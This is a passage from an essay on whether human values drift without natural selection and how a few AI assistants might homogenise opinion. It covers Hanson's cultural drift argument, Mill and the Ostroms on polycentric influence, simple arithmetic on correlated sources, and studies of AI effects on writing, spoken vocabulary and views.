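Hanson thinks it is getting worse. He accepts that cultural evolution gave traditions their value, but he argues that modern life has stopped the process that did so. He published the essay *Beware Cultural Drift* in April 2024, and *My Culture Posts*, his own index, lists dozens of posts on the subject by the following February. *Our Big Oops*, from that month, gives the argument in full:

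1. Humans succeed because they copy one another's behaviour reliably and natural selection works on what they copy.
2. Individuals can easily vary some behaviours, such as technology and business methods. They can't easily vary norms and marks of status, because other people punish those who deviate.
3. Norms of this kind therefore improve mainly through selection between whole cultures. Hanson compares them to the features that define a biological species, which evolve faster when there are many small species.
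4. This works only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and within each culture.
5. Three hundred years ago there was. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures changed slowly, and war, famine and disease destroyed those that went wrong.
6. Today a single elite culture dominates the world, cultures hardly ever die, and the world economy doubles in less than 20 years. Activists push for large changes that have little to do with survival.
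7. Shared norms have therefore probably been drifting away from what helps a culture to last.

An invented example shows why the number of cultures matters. Suppose random changes alter each culture's chances of survival once a generation. Most changes to something that works make it worse, so let the average effect be a loss of one point, with a standard deviation of one point. If the culture with the best chances then replaces all the others, a world of 100 cultures gains about 1.5 points per generation and a world of ten gains about 0.5. A world of three loses about 0.2, and a world of one loses the full point. If no culture ever replaces another, the average loss is one point however many there are.

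Hanson uses "drift" in the broad sense, which includes more than neutral drift. Part of it is a random walk, and part is a predictable return to human nature as rich and peaceful societies drop the habits that poverty and war had forced on farmers. He thinks people are becoming more like foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less work, religion and self-control. Someone who defines the natural course by human psychology would have to count this return as natural, but Hanson considers it part of the danger.

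### Falling birth rates

Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak soon and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews, have been doubling every 20 years and would dominate the world within a few centuries. The arithmetic is right if that rate holds, since today's roughly 400,000 Amish would number about 13 billion after 300 years. If they doubled only every 40 years, there would be about 72 million. Hanson calls his forecast a straightforward projection of trends.

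Low fertility is good evidence that a culture is shrinking, but much weaker evidence that the loss of competing cultures is the cause, since contraception, wealth and girls' schooling could also explain it. The Amish don't settle what the cause is, because Hanson picked them for their high fertility. Still, the Shakers, a separate American sect that forbids sex, have nearly disappeared, as his theory would predict. His other signs of trouble, including mental illness, drug addiction and too much regulation, are even harder to trace to a lack of competing cultures, and he claims only that a link is believable.

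*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a blogger who had interviewed Hanson, disputes Hanson's prediction that innovation will end. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, and he cites a paper by the economist Charles Jones, but Jones wrote that the paper's results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, think universities and research institutions have made progress less dependent on population. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. The blogger still agrees with Hanson that modern culture is badly adapted and getting worse.

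### "Adaptive" and "good"

A more basic objection is that a culture can survive without being good. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks for whom drift is a problem. It argues that if the Amish replace modern liberal culture, selection has worked as it should, and that Hanson's fears, such as the loss of liberal values, matter only to people who already hold those values. A reply under the post, apparently from Hanson, accepts that the worry is about losing what people value in their own culture, and says that Romans who liked their culture should have tried to stop Christians from replacing it.

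In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson also argues that a lineage has to survive before it can achieve anything else. This makes adaptation necessary for long-term aims, but doesn't show which adaptive culture to prefer. A country could probably raise its birth rate by keeping girls out of school, and few people would call that an improvement. On Hanson's account, people also threaten what they hold sacred by trying to protect it from natural selection.

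If Hanson is right, the institute can't defend either 57% or 60% by appealing to the long filter, because the filter was no longer working when opinion moved. Nobody would know for centuries which figure helped a society to last, and even then the question of whether euthanasia is right might still be open.

### Steering, and minds that evolve faster

Hanson, a leading critic of drift, doesn't recommend returning to the old process, which would mean poverty and war or splitting the world into isolated groups. In *The End of Culture*, he proposes to replace accidental change in values with deliberate steering, although he expects most people to resist. People would have to learn to manage cultures, build more competent governments and come to value adaptation more. He suggests, for example, setting up markets to forecast a group's long-term success and rewarding or dismissing its leaders according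 to the forecasts.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, from July 2024, Hanson argues that digital minds would face strong selection, because people could copy them so cheaply that their wages would fall to subsistence. But if fearful humans forced them to keep human values, they would drift along with everyone else, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety work. He is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, where he suggests that competition might produce cultures that adapt again if people let capitalism govern AI systems. A commenter objected that the obvious adaptation for such systems would be to do without humans. Another objection in the comments was that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several things at once, including a culture's spread, its members' number of children and an AI system's profits.

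The 2024 post also uses a natural baseline. Hanson would accept changes in digital minds' values if they were of the same kind and about the same size as the changes humans would have made without digital minds. He therefore uses the human course to judge how much change to tolerate, although he thinks that course may be harmful.

In autumn 2026, Hanson was still writing about the subject every few days on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. One post is titled *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. In another, he warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find something other than mass death and fragmentation to drive adaptation.

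### Aspirations instead of habits

Some AI researchers reject both the natural course of change and current opinion as targets for AI. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should follow what people aspire to and not their flaws. They accept that long biological and cultural evolution shaped human values, but they think it favoured short-term survival and loyalty to the tribe, not the success of large technological societies. Hayek would answer that cultural traditions made large societies possible.

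Kazeev and Phan give examples of common values they don't want AI to copy. About 30% of adults worldwide believe raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten people said getting a job through personal connections was common. Kazeev and Phan regard such habits as sensible responses to bad institutions, but an assistant that helped everyone follow them would make the institutions harder to change.

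Instead, they propose a fixed minimum standard, under which AI should competently solve the user's problem while being factually accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law. Above that minimum, it can adapt to different cultures. They concede that their standard developed in the Western tradition since the Enlightenment, but argue that people can check each part against something other than public opinion, such as whether a statement is true. They prefer this to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better, because someone would first have to work out what that is.

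Kazeev and Phan's standard excludes less than they suggest. Hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and an assistant could describe the practice accurately and honestly. They would point to the medical evidence of harm, but that counts against the practice only for someone who wants to avoid the harm. They say the user's goal determines which outcome matters, and a parent's goal might be immediate obedience. To rule out advice to hit a child, they need a further value, that children's welfare matters more than the parent's wishes, which doesn't follow from accuracy or honesty.

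Euthanasia is probably one of the questions on which they would let AI systems present a range of views, so their standard doesn't favor either 57% or 60%. Under that standard, the institute could still have auditors check whether the assistants made false claims about dying patients, which wouldn't require knowing where opinion would otherwise have gone.

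## Many competing influences compared with a few AI systems

A few companies might supply most of the claims people hear, and auditors who check AI assistants for false claims about dying patients would miss this problem because it can arise even when the claims are true. Someone who accepts that nobody ever had uninfluenced values can still argue that the old influences competed with one another. Parents, priests, advertisers and ministries all tried to change what people valued, and none of them controlled the result. *Polycentric influence* means that many independent sources shape values and none dominates.

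### Mill's Europe and Polanyi's scientists

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill asked why Europe had kept improving while China, as he saw it, had stood still for thousands of years. He thought China had succeeded in making everyone follow the same maxims, whereas Europe owed its progress to a "plurality of paths". Its classes and nations differed greatly. Each would gladly have made the others live its way, but attempts to do so rarely succeeded for long, and in time each group accepted some of the good that the others had found.

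In Mill's account, Europeans were intolerant and influenced one another, but they benefited because no group prevailed over the rest. His contrast with China relied on a Victorian stereotype, so it is poor evidence that variety causes progress. He also thought Europe was already losing its variety because people had begun to read and hear the same things. He blamed this on schools, better communications, commerce and the growing power of public opinion.

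*Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) traces the modern version of the idea to Michael Polanyi's *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Polanyi argued that science succeeds because researchers choose their own problems and adjust to one another's results. He thought that if a single authority directed them, they would achieve no more together than the person in charge could achieve alone.

The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom applied the idea to American cities, where reformers in the 1960s wanted to merge overlapping local agencies. The Ostroms and their colleagues compared police departments and surveyed residents of 109 cities. Places with small, medium and large departments generally did better than places with one or two large ones.

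For the Ostroms, a polycentric system needs many decision-makers, with new ones free to enter and old ones free to leave. The participants also need reasons to enforce general rules and an orderly way to revise them. Applied to values, this means people can start a newspaper, a church or an AI company, its followers can leave, and rivals can't silence one another by force. A country with a hundred armed factions has many sources of influence but isn't polycentric in this sense, and neither is a country where one owner writes the editorials for a hundred newspapers.

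### How far a hundred rivals cancel out

Some arithmetic shows how much independence matters. Suppose each of *n* sources would move the institute's survey item by some number of points if people listened to nobody else. Some sources would push agreement up and others down, with an average of zero and a spread of *s*. If people give every source equal weight, opinion moves by the average of all the pushes. The spread of that average is

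*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*),

where *r* is the correlation between any two sources' pushes. It is 0 if one source's push tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always push alike.

This is because each push has a part that all the sources share and a part of its own. The variance, which is the square of the spread, is *r* × *s*² for the shared part and (1 − *r*) × *s*² for the separate part. Averaging over *n* sources divides the variance of the separate parts by *n*, because they tend to cancel out, but leaves the variance of the shared part unchanged.

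The table gives the typical movement in points when *s* is 10.

| Number of sources | Independent (*r* = 0) | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 9.0 |

A hundred independent sources typically move opinion by one point, or 0.10*s*. If the correlation between them is 0.5, they move it by about seven points, or 0.71*s*, about as much as two independent sources would. Adding a million equally correlated sources would hardly change this. We therefore learn little about polycentric influence by counting newspapers, churches or AI companies unless we also know how alike they are.

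This is an illustration, not a model of public opinion. It assumes that all sources are equally strong and equally correlated with one another, that their pushes average out, and that people listen to every source equally. The last assumption matters most for AI. If one assistant supplies half of what people hear and 99 independent sources share the other half, opinion typically moves by five points instead of one. The formula also assumes that pushes in either direction are equally likely. If every source leaned the same way, as advertisers do when they suggest that buying things improves life, the common lean would have its full effect no matter how many sources there were.

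### Whether rival models answer alike

Jiang and colleagues (2025) claimed that language models from different companies form an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They used a language model to label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and fewer mentioned a fire, a currency or a train. They also examined answers from 43 models shared by Jiang's team, and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. They conclude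 that the answers have one dominant idea and many rare ones, not two clusters. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues also question how Jiang's team measured similarity. The team treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would differ greatly anyway. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, they found that 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained.

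Nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts. People compared time to a river long before language models existed, and a random sample of people might also do so very often. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the published evidence doesn't establish the hivemind, not that it is unreal. Whether influence is polycentric likewise depends on whether AI systems are more alike than the teachers, newspapers and friends whose influence they partly replace.

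The river result suggests that competition between companies doesn't make their models independent. We can't use it to estimate *r*, because we can infer little about models' views on euthanasia from their preference for one metaphor. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) cites evidence that language models lean towards Western views and represent people elsewhere inaccurately. If models from several companies share that lean, people can't avoid it by choosing between them.

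### Better stories that resemble one another

Models can also make people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, reviews several such findings. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays varied less from author to author when people wrote them with a language model. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues saw the same convergence when people used a model to generate ideas, although each user felt more productive. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that the style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

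These results concern the loss of both varied ideas and varied style, and losing varied ideas matters more for collective values. The preregistered study *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) measured how closely each metaphor resembled the others written under the same condition. The metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but stayed varied when people supplied the ideas and AI only polished the wording.

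The effect therefore depends on how people use the systems. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model in which writers adapt to a language model and the model learns from what they write. A shared language model can reduce variety to a low level, while writers' own preferences and personalised models can preserve it. This result is theoretical, but it identifies personalisation as a possible remedy. But in simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant that reflects its user's past views also makes it harder for the user to move beyond them. People may then stay different from one another while each encounters fewer competing views.

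### "Delve" in unscripted speech

Speech is a better test than submitted text of whether people have absorbed a word, because the text may contain words that a machine chose and the person never thought about. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words typical of ChatGPT in podcasts, and they later extended the study to April 2026. They kept 824,634 English episodes, about 737,000 hours, that a trained classifier judged to be unscripted.

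A *synthetic control* was used to estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. It is a weighted mixture of other words that ChatGPT doesn't particularly favour, whose combined use followed the same course as "delve" before the release in November 2022. The mixture's use after the release serves as the baseline. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above this baseline between 13 and 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%).

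Use of the word rose by 32% in education podcasts, though this was only borderline significant, and by 31% in business podcasts. It rose by 9% in a sample from all categories and fell by 7% in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer. The researchers found no comparable change when they ran the same analysis for 28 earlier dates.

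Use of "delve" then fell, and by the last six months of the data it was 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. Yakura and colleagues suspect that speakers began to avoid the word once the press had made it known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it much less. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their expected level.

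This reversal is evidence that people can resist a common source. But they need to notice its influence, and most people don't. The same researchers had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

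Hardly anyone cares whether they say "mug" or "cup", so people have little reason to resist influence on such choices. They may guard their views on euthanasia more carefully. But the source of influence in the podcast study was concentrated. For about 18 months, millions of people talked to one dominant model, and any change OpenAI made to its models' vocabulary reached all of them. Yakura and colleagues compare this to early broadcasting, with many listeners and few speakers. In their simulation, a well-connected source whose preference never changes spreads that preference much further than an equally stubborn person placed at random, and influences people who have no contact with it.

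### Suggestions that shift opinions

Writing assistants can also move opinions on public questions. In March 2026, researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere reported two experiments with more than 2,500 people, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some received sentence completions from an AI system that the researchers had told to favour one side. Those participants ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale.

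The shift also occurred among participants who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did little to reduce the shift. Because the researchers built in the bias, the experiments show how a biased assistant could influence people but don't measure how biased real assistants are.

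Search engines offer a similar opportunity to influence people. A page of links shows several sources, while an AI summary at the top gives a single account. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages with or without such a summary. Those who saw one reported attitudes, intentions and support for policies closer to its stance. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but position made no difference to intentions or policy support.

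The combined size of these effects depends on how many people are exposed to them and how long they last. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people draft and refine text with AI. Neither experiment establishes whether the change lasts, and most of the effect of a persuasive conversation with a chatbot fades within months. Small lasting effects could still matter if people encountered the same slant every day, because competing influences would no longer cancel it out.

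### One broadcaster, one curriculum

One objection is that influence in the past was often not polycentric. The Nazi government controlled schools, youth groups and the press. China's textbook reform reached every province but one. The BBC was Britain's only licensed broadcaster until commercial television began in 1955. A villager in medieval Europe might have heard one priest on moral questions for a lifetime. Polycentric influence therefore does not describe what many people had before AI.

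The objection shows that influence has not always been polycentric, but polycentric influence can still serve as a standard. By that standard, a country with one broadcaster did badly in 1950, and a country with one AI assistant would do badly now. A defender of plurality can therefore criticise both, whereas a defender of natural values has to treat the broadcaster as part of the natural course.

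A ministry's curriculum usually stopped at the national border, so the world had many official views even when each country had only one. Leading AI companies, by contrast, sell the same models in many countries. Old monopolies also left gaps. In Indonesia, for example, families turned to Islamic schools in response to state ones. A personal assistant could reach into the home, where parents had been able to contradict what schools taught. But people can switch off an assistant, whereas German children could not opt out of the Hitler Youth.

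### Wider for each person, narrower for everyone

AI may also widen the range of views a person encounters. A woman whose neighbours all belong to one church can ask an assistant for the best arguments for and against euthanasia, including ones nobody in her town would make. Schaeffer and colleagues found that simply changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of models' answers, so users can get less common ideas by asking.

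A few AI systems can shift a country's views more than many competing influences do, even if each person is swayed less. Suppose a country has 100 towns, each with one independent newspaper that typically moves its readers by ten points in either direction. Across the country, these effects mostly cancel out, so the national figure typically moves by only one point. Now suppose everyone divides their attention equally between their town paper and the same AI assistant, which would also typically move people by ten points on its own. Each reader now hears two independent sources, so the typical push on them falls from ten points to about seven. But the typical push on the national figure rises from one point to about five, because everyone shares the second source.

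The reader has gained, but the country has become more exposed to a single mistake. Doshi and Hauser found the same pattern in stories, which improved individually but became more alike. Whether real assistants expose people to a wider range of views has to be measured, and a test that looks only at individual users would miss the national effect.

### A limit on influence, not a destination

Even if everyone agreed to protect plurality, a developer could not use it to choose a target. Many independent sources could take the survey item to 45% or 65%, and neither figure would be more polycentric than the other. Polanyi accepted the same about science, where, as Aligica and Tarko quote him, independent researchers cooperate towards a result that none of them knows in advance.

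Competition law works in a similar way. A regulator can ban price-fixing without knowing the right price. But economists have separate reasons to think competition serves buyers, and the Ostroms could ask residents how well the police had served them. Scientists share an ideal of truth and can test their ideas by experiment. Polanyi thought justice was a similar ideal, which people approach by trial and error, but there is no agreed test for whether a society has come closer to it. Antisemitic parties won seats in imperial Germany while competing with many others, so plurality doesn't guarantee good values.

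The best reply is that competing influences make it easier to correct mistakes. If one source dominates and is wrong about how to treat the dying, few people will have heard the arguments against it. Mill feared that people who have lived for some time without diversity soon become unable to imagine it. Schmer-Galunder makes a related point with the example of 18th-century German foresters, who replaced mixed woodland with neat rows of timber trees. Yields rose at first, and the damage to the soil became visible only after generations. The analogy is a warning, not evidence, since a forest's health is much easier to measure than a culture's. The argument also resembles Hanson's worry that a single world culture can't correct itself, although he wants competition between whole societies, not just between sources.

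This argument protects a variety of sources of influence, and it protects a variety of opinions only as a consequence. Mill thought differences were worth keeping even when some were for the worse, but a defender of polycentric influence doesn't have to agree. Americans once disagreed about interracial marriage and now largely agree, which is no loss if they were free to hear both sides.

### Measuring rivalry

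Unlike a natural baseline, the concentration of influence leaves traces that the polling institute could observe. It could ask respondents where they last heard an argument about euthanasia, calculate each source's share, and add up the squared shares. One divided by that sum gives an effective number of sources. If ten sources each had a tenth at the first survey, the effective number would be ten. If ten years later an assistant had half and the other ten sources had 5% each, the effective number would be 3.6, even though there were now 11 sources. Records of what people read and watched would be more reliable than their memories, since people often fail to notice what has influenced them.

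The institute could also put a hundred moral statements to each company's assistant, several times each, and record which way it leaned. Differences between the assistants would show the part of their leanings that competition can cancel, but not the part they all share. To detect the shared part, the institute needs an outside comparison, such as newspapers, people in other countries or books from before 2022, and choosing one raises some of the same questions as choosing a baseline.

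An experiment could avoid part of this difficulty by randomly assigning people to use different companies' assistants, or none, for a year. If all the groups with assistants shifted in the same direction and the group without one did not, the rival assistants would share a bias. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a smaller design that could be adapted. People write with no AI, one general assistant or two assistants in different roles, and the researchers compare how much ideas vary across writers. For the institute's purposes, the two assistants would have to come from different companies, since a single model may keep most of its leanings in both roles.

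The institute could also adapt the method Yakura and colleagues used for "delve" in the podcast study. If it has asked dozens of questions every year, it could combine the ones assistants say little about into a synthetic control for the euthanasia question, and so estimate how much agreement rose because of AI. This would work only if assistants had not influenced answers to those other questions, which becomes less plausible as people consult them about more of their lives.
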